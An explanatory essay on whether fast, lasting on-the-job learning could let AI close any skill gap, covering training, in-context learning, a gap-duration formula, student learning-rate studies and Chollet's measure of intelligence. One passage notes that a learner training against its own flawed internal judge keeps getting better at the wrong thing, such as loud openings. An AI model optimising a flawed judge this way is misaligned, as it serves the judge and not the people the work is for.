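# Learning efficiency and continual learning: could one ability let an AI acquire every skill it lacks?

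## The question and the background it needs

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to make lasting improvements while in use, without losing what it could already do. People routinely do something similar. A new video editor at a podcast may be slow and make small mistakes in the first week. After six months, the editor knows which moments the audience likes and which cuts the host can't stand, mostly without anyone having written it down. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, may well start out ahead of the editor, but it starts every session in the same state, without having learned from earlier ones.

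The example comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast and estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours making small tools for the show, built on language models. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do whatever a person can.) The score bothered him less than being unable to raise it with feedback: "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Goedecke also compares models with new hires, who become experts on their employer's systems if they stay long enough.

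Whether this is an inconvenience or the main thing missing from current AI depends partly on what changes inside a model when it learns and why those changes stop.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. The weights usually start as random values, and training adjusts them. They store what the model has learned.

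Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. An algorithm then looks at the token that did come next and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the error is about 0.69; if it gave it one chance in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. For every weight, the algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

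new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Each step is small because the same weights also have to work for all the other texts, so training takes a great many steps. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for one recent model. Its developers copied the compatible part of an older model's weights instead of starting from random ones. They then trained the model on 10 trillion tokens of broad text, another trillion from the same collection after stricter quality filtering, and 0.9 trillion more to prepare it for very long inputs. For the leading models, this stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for policymakers.

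Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In fine-tuning, developers train this model further on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Each stage, including pretraining, works by changing the weights.

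### What happens when the model goes into use

Deployment is the period in which a trained model is in use, whether by the public or inside the company that built it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. The essay gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that finished training in January. It doesn't know about a software library released in March, and it keeps making the same mistake in a team's code after a hundred corrections.

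Developers update their models by collecting feedback, then fine-tuning, testing and releasing a new version. Bengio and colleagues call this "continual fine-tuning", and it lets the developer avoid repeating the whole pretraining. The name is a little misleading here because the version people are using does not improve. The developer also chooses what the next version will learn, so it may or may not include a correction that a user made to the current one.

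The interval can be much shorter than that. In a podcast conversation reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement), Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said that the coding-software firm Cursor tests its model Composer internally every five hours. Cursor deploys the new version if it has improved and discards it otherwise, so the model must still pass a test before what it has learned is put to use.

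Continuing to train a model while people use it carries risks. Changing a network's weights to fit new data can wipe out its old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, points out another risk, which is that malicious users could easily train a model to be racist if every piece of user feedback changed its weights.

A model with frozen weights can still give different answers, because each answer also depends on the context window. This is the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates with 25 novels. Solar Open 2 has room for 1 million, or about a dozen novels. That is ample for a conversation but far less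 than the roughly 12 trillion tokens of its pretraining, which would fill 150 million novels by the same conversion.

A model can get better at a task by using material in its context window, with its weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given several worked examples of a newly invented notation will often handle the next case correctly. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020.

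Not everyone would call this learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes to the weights. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense, though with a limited ability to generalise. It grants that deducing an answer from examples is not always learning, since the model does not explicitly encode what it observed. The disagreement is partly about words, and for an employer it probably matters less than the fact that the improvement depends on the examples and disappears when they leave the context window.

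This also holds for chat products that recall a user's name or job from weeks ago. They rely on the harness, the program around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness saves a note in a database and later puts it back into the context window. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories but gets surprisingly far with clues tattooed on his body. People disagree about how much of an experienced employee's knowledge would fit into such notes.

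### An uneven profile of skills

Training produces very uneven skills. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that the proof at first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

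That same week, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, but still can't be his video editor. He also counts people's ability to master an unfamiliar video game very quickly among the key differences between people and current AI. A forecast by the researcher Ege Erdil also suggests where AI is still weak. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects that by 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

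Bengio and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". Each low point is a capability gap, meaning a skill that an AI system lacks but that people or other systems have.

Gaps in AI's skills have different causes. Some come from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. More Ethiopian text would presumably help. Doing laundry takes a robot as well as a model. Much of what a good video editor knows concerns one show, one host and one audience, and develops on the job, so a developer probably couldn't put it into the training data beforehand, however much text it collected.

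Gaps also close, sometimes quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ran to December 2025, listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. That judgement was out of date in less than a year. The gap closed because developers built better models, not because the frozen models of 2025 got better at mathematics by working through their users' problems.

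### The claim, and the two abilities inside it

The 2025 models could not pick up an unfamiliar skill from a little experience, while in use, and keep it. If a system could, any gap in its skills would last only until it had met the task and practised it for a while. Nobody would have to assemble a dataset or train a new version first, and the developer would not need to foresee every skill that users might want. An ability that lets a system acquire the other abilities it lacks is a keystone capability, and the claim is that fast and lasting learning is one.

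The claim joins two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. Learning efficiency is how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Retention is the part of continual learning that makes a gain last beyond the session that produced it.

Current language models have some learning efficiency but not continual learning, as Patel found when he wrote essays with one. He sometimes gave a model an outline and asked for one passage at a time. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He rewrote a paragraph himself, showed the model his version and told it bluntly what he thought of its own. After that, it could start to make good suggestions for the next paragraph. A few paragraphs of correction had taught it something of his taste, which is quick learning by any ordinary standard, but it lost all of this when the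 session ended because nothing in the session had changed its weights. The improvement is one user's impression of models from mid-2025, and nobody measured it.

Pretraining, by contrast, stores knowledge in the weights, where it persists across sessions, but it requires trillions of tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats this combination as a paradox, because language models have a superhuman memory yet cannot accumulate knowledge from experience over time.

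An AI would need both to learn efficiently and to retain what it learns. Without retention, even a quick learner would have to relearn its job every morning. A system that retained everything but needed thousands of examples for each new skill would learn too slowly from a host who offers three corrections a week.

The claim's value depends on three questions. The first is whether the ability would be sufficient. Practice requires something to practise on and some sign of whether an attempt went well, and not every job provides these. Some tasks also require a body, so an AI without hands couldn't fold laundry however fast it learned.

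Even some people who find the lack of this ability frustrating doubt that AI needs it to become powerful. Patel still cannot hand his editing to GPT-6, yet he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. He reasons that machines can check many results in AI research, so AI systems can become good at it without first being good employees, and can then speed up progress on everything else. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks larger versions of today's systems will end up indistinguishable from human learners anyway.

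The remaining question is how much of this ability exists now. Researchers have built many systems that take in new information after training by changing their weights, storing notes, using very long contexts or combining these methods. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that existing tests do not settle what such systems have learned. A system may repeat a new fact correctly but fail to combine it with what it already knew, or keep an old belief that the new fact has made false.

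## The argument that a fast learner's gaps are temporary

A system that cannot do a task now may still be able to make itself capable of it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can already do, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could do after first developing the means.

Bostrom compared three imagined kinds of superintelligence: a human-like mind that runs much faster, a large group of smaller minds working together, and a single mind of much higher quality. Each would be better than the others at some tasks. A group, for example, does well on work that splits into parts. But according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom argued that each kind could eventually create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. He put present-day people in the same class, supposing that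 they will one day build a superintelligence. Indirect reach is therefore a poor guide to how long a gap will last, since a gap that closes within days counts the same as one that closes in three centuries.

Bostrom was thinking mostly of engineering, in which one system designs a better one. Patel's June 2025 essay focused on a shorter route, learning on the job. He argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. If an AI could do this, its copies could work in many jobs at once and "amalgamate their learnings", which no human employee can do, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

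Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, includes this idea in his description of superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagined releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which he thought was five to 20 years away. It would not know very much at first. It would then become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that already knows every job, and Sutskever said yes.

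### Four premises

Each of the three supplies part of an argument that none of them sets out step by step. Put together, it needs four premises:

1. The system can obtain experience that teaches the missing skill.
2. It needs about as little of that experience as a person does.
3. What it learns lasts, and later lessons build on it.
4. What one copy learns, all copies can use.

If all of these hold, each gap lasts only as long as the copies take to gather the experience.

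Some of the premises matter more than others. A system that can't get the relevant experience, or can't keep what it learns, will not close the gap. A system that needs more experience than a person, or whose copies don't share what they learn, can still close it, but later. A single AI that learned as well as a person would presumably take years to become a doctor, so Patel's picture of one AI learning every job depends heavily on copies sharing what they learn.

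The word "learns" may also cover several abilities. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago whom Transformer interviewed, thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old memories. A system could be good at one of these and poor at the others.

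### How long is temporary?

A simple formula helps here. It is only an illustration, and neither Bostrom, Patel nor Sutskever proposed it:

time to close a gap = unavoidable delay + experience needed / (copies × experience per copy per day)

The unavoidable delay is any wait that extra copies cannot shorten, such as the time before an outcome becomes known. Learning efficiency affects how much experience is needed. The formula optimistically assumes that copies share everything perfectly and that each copy learns as much in a day as any other. A gap is temporary if the time the formula gives is shorter than the period that matters. A gap of seven years would be temporary relative to a career, but not relative to the life of most software.

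Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that a person and a fast-learning AI both need 4,000 hours of practice to become good at bookkeeping, and that each copy of the AI gets eight hours of practice a day. An accountant checks the books for mistakes at the end of the month, which adds an unavoidable delay of 30 days. A single copy needs 30 + 4,000/8 = 530 days. A hundred copies, each keeping the books of a different business, need 30 + 4,000/(100 × 8) = 35 days. A thousand copies need 30.5 days, and adding more hardly helps.

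Copies can also make up for slow learning. If the AI needs 100 times as much practice as a person, or 400,000 hours, 100 copies take 530 days, but 10,000 copies bring that back down to 35. A reader commenting on Patel's follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that a collective of AI agents might need a thousand times more data than a person to get good at something and still learn new jobs faster than people do, because it has tens of thousands of copies collecting data. However, each of the 10,000 copies needs its own set of books to practise on.

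They also need those books to be alike. Suppose an AI has to learn one client's odd habits, which takes 40 corrections, and the client makes one a day. The gap then takes 40 days to close, however many copies there are. Patel argued in the December essay that people underrate how much of most jobs is like this. He gave the example of a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel answered that it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next laboratory's small task. A human-like learner would pick up each task on the spot, so its ability to learn from a few corrections is more valuable here than its number of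 copies.

For other skills, such as judging which young companies will repay a seven-year loan, the feedback takes years. Suppose an AI lender develops good judgement after seeing how 500 loans turn out, and each copy of it makes one loan a day. A single copy needs 500 days to make the loans and another seven years to see how the last one turns out, or a little over eight years in total. A thousand copies could make the loans in half a day, but they would still have to wait seven years for the results. Both estimates assume that one batch of results is enough. If the lender has to try a policy, see how it works out and then try a better one, each round takes at least another seven years.

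| Gap | One copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping in general | 530 days | 35 days | 30.5 days |
| The habits of one client | 40 days | 40 days | 40 days |
| Judging seven-year loans | 3,055 days | 2,560 days | 2,555.5 days |

A bank that has kept its files can remove the delay by giving the system thousands of past loans whose outcomes are already known, provided the files include what a good lender would have noticed at the time. Early signs, such as a missed payment in the first year, would also help.

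Finally, some tasks allow only one attempt. The optimistic comment about collectives makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. If learning the skill takes 20 wars and there is only one, the formula gives no answer, because the system never gets enough experience. Unless the system already has the skill from practising something else, it has to manage without, so the gap isn't temporary even for a perfect learner.

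### Experience that is noisy, slow or out of reach

Lending and war show two ways experience can be hard to get. A more common problem is feedback that arrives promptly but is hard to interpret.

A video editor who changes the way episodes open can't easily tell whether the change helped, because audiences vary from week to week for other reasons. Suppose the new opening raises the share of viewers who finish an episode from 50% to 52%. By the usual statistical rule for comparing two percentages, the editor needs roughly 10,000 viewers of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and four times as many if the difference is half that size. No learning algorithm can reliably detect such differences from 500 viewers, because the data doesn't contain enough information.

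A host can explain in one sentence that a joke came too early, which would take months to learn from viewing figures. People also judge their own work. In a comment on Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result itself, and then adjusting. He argued that reinforcement learning could work the same way. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own results and at learning much from each one, but he saw these as differences of degree and said AI was improving at both.

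Sutskever gave a similar account of learning to drive in the interview with Patel. A teenager doesn't get a score for every turn of the wheel but immediately senses how badly the driving is going, and is ready to drive after about ten hours. In reinforcement learning, a value function is the part of a system that estimates how well things are going. Sutskever considers the human value function remarkably robust, with a few exceptions involving addiction.

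A good internal judge therefore lets a system learn more from scarce feedback, but only if its judgements are correct. Greenblatt's requirement was that they stay correct even when the system is training hard to satisfy them. An editor program that has come to overrate loud openings will keep getting better at producing them. This seems to me a real limit, rather than an engineering detail, for tasks where nobody can say what good work looks like until much later.

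Physical experiments also delay learning. A crop takes a season to grow, and a durability test can take ten years. In a laboratory, the number of benches may limit practice long before the number of AI copies does. When Patel asked how fast an economy full of such learners would grow, Sutskever made the general point that the world is very big and much of it moves at its own speed.

The lack of a body may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. With very little training, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely. Patel concluded in the December essay that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, and that a human-like learner would largely solve it. Robot developers collect examples of laundry folding in a thousand different homes because they don't have such a learner.

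Simulation is the main reply to the problem that real-world experience is slow and expensive to gather. A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking anything, and Sutskever grants that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training. In self-play, where copies of a system compete with each other, the system needs computing power but no outside data. But Sutskever thinks the older forms of self-play suit only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

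Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed raise a more basic objection in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They propose a "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations. This is a good reason to expect that simulation will rarely replace real experience altogether, but a weaker reason to expect simulation to fail, because a simulator can leave out most of the world and still teach a skill if it gets the relevant part right. A flight simulator, for example, doesn't need realistic passengers. For an unfamiliar task, though, finding out which part is relevant often takes real experience.

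The other main reply is transfer, meaning that practice on one task improves performance on another. Someone who can drive a car already has some of the skill needed to drive a van. People also rely on transfer for tasks that allow only one attempt. The Apollo 11 crew had never landed on the Moon, but they had spent a long time practising the parts of a landing on Earth. For an AI, however, this reply depends on the ability to generalize, and Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with the models of 2025 was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

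Some skills also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Patel's example in the June essay is a child learning the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. If each student instead got one attempt, left at the first mistake, and passed written instructions to the next, no instructions would be good enough to let a student play Charlie Parker. Patel was criticising models that can only read such instructions, so the example is not an objection to a system that can practise. It does mean that such a system needs access to a saxophone, or to the job it is meant to learn.

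Learning efficiency alone doesn't give a system access to secret knowledge, such as a chip factory's unpublished methods. The system could try to rediscover them, but it would need roughly as much experience as the people who invented them, which is more than an apprentice needs to learn them by watching. The factory could also train the system as it would a new engineer, but would probably require it to keep what it learned confidential.

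### How much practice a new skill takes

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, are the basis for a mathematical objection to the premise that a system could learn from as little experience as a person does. Roughly, they show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose each object has three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of object, and some unknown rule labels each kind good or bad. A learner has seen the right labels for five kinds and must predict the other three. There are eight ways to label those three, and all of them fit what the learner has seen. If every rule is equally likely, the learner will get 1.5 of the three right on average whatever it predicts, which is no better than tossing a coin. It can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and its assumptions favour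 the likely ones.

So nothing can learn every conceivable task quickly, but the argument about gaps concerns only skills that people or other systems have, in a world with a good deal of regularity. People show that fast learning is possible in such a world. The theorems do mean that a learner has no single learning speed that holds for all tasks. Its speed depends on how well its assumptions and prior knowledge fit the task, which is why the AI researcher François Chollet takes prior knowledge into account when he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

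Sutskever thinks much of people's speed at learning vision, hearing and movement may come from prior knowledge that evolution supplied. He believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a small child who spends most of the time at home sees little variety. The ten hours of driving practice therefore build on abilities people already have. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them well. Sutskever infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period."

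If he is right, there is a general method of learning for AI developers to find. But the inference has a gap, because even a recent skill like mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

Evidence on how people differ from each other gives another view of prior knowledge. Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues (2023) studied 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, who were using tutoring software, online courses and educational games. Their statistical model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate:

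log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Both terms also vary with the skill the student is practising. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 65% is about 0.62 and 80% is about 1.39.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates the main results. The typical student began at about 65% accuracy and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, the study's threshold for mastery. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, compared with about four for a student at the 75th percentile. For learning rate, students at the same percentiles needed eight and seven attempts, so students seemed to differ very little in how fast they improved, although they differed a great deal in where they started.

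*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, confirmed this pattern with more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also reports it in college chemistry, where students' starting knowledge of mathematical topics varied strongly but their learning rate was nearly independent of their preparation in mathematics.

The size of the effect is less certain. Lee and colleagues refitted the model on 20 of the original datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through hundreds of attempts is flatter than a line through ten. Another is that some tutoring programs move students on once they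 have mastered a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer attempts.

Skycak raises a different problem in *Critique of Paper*: the measurement begins after the lesson. A student who learns a lot from the initial explanation appears in the data to have high starting knowledge, even if they knew nothing the day before. Part of the difference between four attempts and 13 may therefore come from learning speed after all.

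For the argument about AI, the study supports the modest conclusion that a learner that already knows a lot can master a new skill in far fewer attempts, without improving any faster per attempt. This favours language models, which know more than any student. The original study also found that learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. If the same is roughly true of AI, how long a gap lasts will depend heavily on which skill is missing.

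The study compared people only with other people, so it does not show that an AI would learn at a human rate. It also does not cover slow or ambiguous feedback. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger's coauthor Paulo Carvalho stresses that the software created favourable conditions, in which students actively answered questions and got immediate feedback. Those conditions resemble the bookkeeping case much more than the lending one.

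### Keeping lessons and sharing them

A learner doesn't have to retain everything it learns. A writer in Transformer passed calculus 12 years ago and expects to fail it today, but that doesn't mean people can't learn. Forgetting does, however, limit how many gaps can be closed at the same time. Suppose that each month a system learns 20 new skills and loses a tenth of those it has. It will level off at 200 skills, where its monthly gains and losses are equal. If its work calls for 1,000 skills, it will lack 800 of them at any moment, even though each gap is temporary and it could learn any particular skill within weeks.

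Unlike the rest of the argument, sharing between copies has no human precedent, so there is less evidence to judge it by. The simplest method would be to average the copies' weights, but this can erase a skill. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by two weights in turn. If one copy has the weights 2 and 3 and another has −2 and −3, both multiply their input by 6. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network has lost a skill that both copies had. Copies that start from the same weights and change them only a little are less likely to end up so far apart.

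Lessons can also conflict in their content. One business may count a sale when it sends the invoice, and another when the money arrives. Each copy has learned the right rule for its own client, but a merged system must also learn which rule applies to which client.

An alternative is to collect the agents' experience and train one model on all of it. Patel reports in the December essay that the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested something similar, with specialised agents doing jobs and a central "hive mind" model learning from them in batches. That avoids averaging, but the central model still has to learn a lot of new material without losing old skills. Employers also have to allow the experience to be shared outside their companies.

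Even with perfect sharing, adding copies would bring diminishing returns. Patel expects each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot, the next 1,000 to add less, and the millionth to see hardly anything the others missed. Sutskever made a similar point about copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. If what the copies learn together grew only with the square root of their number, 1,000 bookkeepers would learn about 32 times as much as one, and the gap would take 46 days to close instead of 30.5. That delay is small, but it would be large for a slow learner that relied on having many copies.

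Computing power is another limit, which the four premises don't cover. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI able to learn on the job might not quickly become a superintelligence if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing power. A company would then have to choose which gaps were worth closing.

Sutskever expects that kind of choice to shape the market. One company will use a huge amount of computing power and experience to become very good at litigation, for example, and its competitors will choose other specialities rather than learn it all again. Patel objected that a company with the first human-like learner could put a copy into every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but had a strong intuition that it would not happen.

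## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

How long a gap in a system's skills lasts depends partly on how much experience the system needs to learn something new, and its existing skills are a poor guide to that. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the process that produces skills, with skill as only its output. He proposed measuring intelligence by learning efficiency, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency.

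### Two ways to buy a skill

Developers can raise a system's skill at a task without improving its ability to learn. One way is to build in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had attracted researchers because people use planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play it well. Deep Blue relied on shortcuts instead, so researchers learned how to build a chess computer but very little about how people think.

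The other way is to add data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations, with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. The program hardly generalizes, but if its developer can generate unlimited examples, as in a video game, it can become as good as the developer likes. Chollet thought the leading AI systems of 2019 were closer to this than their results suggested. OpenAI Five beat top players of the team game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice, although it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win.

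In people, skill is decent evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The inference fails for a system that got the skill some other way. If an engineer works out how to answer one type of IQ-test question and writes a program that does it, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer.

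This argument works best against narrow systems. A language model that can do thousands of tasks, many of which its developers never considered, is harder to dismiss as a lookup table. But very broad training data can produce broad skill, so breadth alone doesn't show how well the model would learn something absent from its data.

### Reading the formula

Chollet's formal definition separates a learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task and writes a "skill program", which is then tested without further help. In one of his examples, the learner is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the trained network.

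He measures knowledge using algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros contains little information, because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The same method can measure how much of the information in one thing another thing supplies. If 300 bits of instructions are enough to turn a related program into a 1,000-bit program, the related program supplies 70% of the information.

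Let S be the shortest skill program that does a task well enough, H(S) its length, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest instructions that produce S from X. Chollet's definition is then:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × sum over successful curricula of (p × GD / (P + E))]

The average covers a system's scope, which is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that matter to whoever is measuring. For each task, θ is the threshold of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of solving it. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people. Because the scope includes only what the system can learn, a system that could learn just one task, but very efficiently, would get a high average. Chollet therefore says that a fair comparison of two systems needs a shared set of tasks and a threshold that both can reach.

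A curriculum, which has probability p, consists of the situations the learner meets during practice, its responses and the feedback it receives. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold, so if a learner succeeds six times in ten, the four failures add nothing to its score. Better teaching also raises the score.

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner has before it starts:

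P = (H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)) / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess learner that also contains an encyclopedia of botany pays almost nothing for it.

E stands for experience. At each step of practice, Chollet counts how much of the information still missing from the learner the new data could have supplied:

E = sum over steps of (H(S | learner) − H(S | learner and new data)) / H(S)

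Noise doesn't add to a learner's experience, and neither does repeating a lesson the learner has already taken in. Repetition does count if the learner missed the lesson the first time. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a 100-step course and a slow one needs all 100, the fast learner's experience stops growing after step ten.

GD is generalization difficulty. If R is the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice, then:

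GD = H(S | R and learner at the start) / H(S)

This is the share of the solution still missing after combining the learner's starting knowledge with the simplest behaviour that worked during practice. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. During practice, the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The test then includes −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it kept information that looked useless during practice. He compares the short rule to a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible, whom nobody would call well educated.

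### Two systems learn a card game

Suppose two systems, A and B, have to learn an unfamiliar card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. A's developer has built in knowledge about card games that supplies 700 of those bits, while B starts with 200. For simplicity, assume that both systems always reach the threshold and end up with that shortest program, and that ω and θ are 1.

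A lacks 300 bits and B lacks 800, so each must get at least that much from practice. A misses much of the information the first time, so its experience adds up to 800 bits. B misses less and needs 1,000. Suppose also that the simplest behaviour that works during practice would leave A 240 bits short of the solution and B 600 bits short.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.70 | 0.20 |
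| Experience | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Score | 0.24 / 1.50 = 0.16 | 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50 |

B scores about three times as high as A, even though it practised more and plays no better. This is partly because B absorbed 800 of the 1,000 bits available to it, while A absorbed only 300 of 800.

However, B would also score higher if both were perfect learners. A's experience would then be 0.3 and B's 0.8, so priors and experience would add up to 1 for each, and the scores would be 0.24 and 0.60. Each bit of built-in knowledge replaces one bit of practice in the denominator, so the scores differ only because of the numerator, which is smaller for A because it had less left to work out. A system that started with all 1,000 bits would score zero, however well it played.

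### Older definitions

The psychologist H. Woodrow had already defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes his definition among 70 or so from psychology, AI research and dictionaries. In another, the AI researcher Roger Schank defines intelligence as getting better over time.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter thought Woodrow's definition exposed a basic disagreement about whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. In *Universal Intelligence*, also from 2007, they argued that the answer depends on the time allowed. Solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, but given enough time, a vast number of guesses may be enough. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem permits. This is close to Chollet's view,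 but their measure works quite differently.

Their measure places an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and adds up the reward it can expect:

universal intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward, which can't exceed 1 in any environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent that earned the maximum reward in one 25-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 100,000 times less than one that earned a tenth of the maximum in one 5-bit environment. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

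An agent that learns faster usually collects more reward, so it scores higher on this measure. But an agent whose designer had built in the right behaviour for many simple environments would collect the same reward without learning anything. It would score almost nothing on those environments under Chollet's formula.

Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible environments. He thinks human intelligence is broad but specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to measure AI on tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter, whose scale does cover all possible environments, accept that a person might not score especially high on it.

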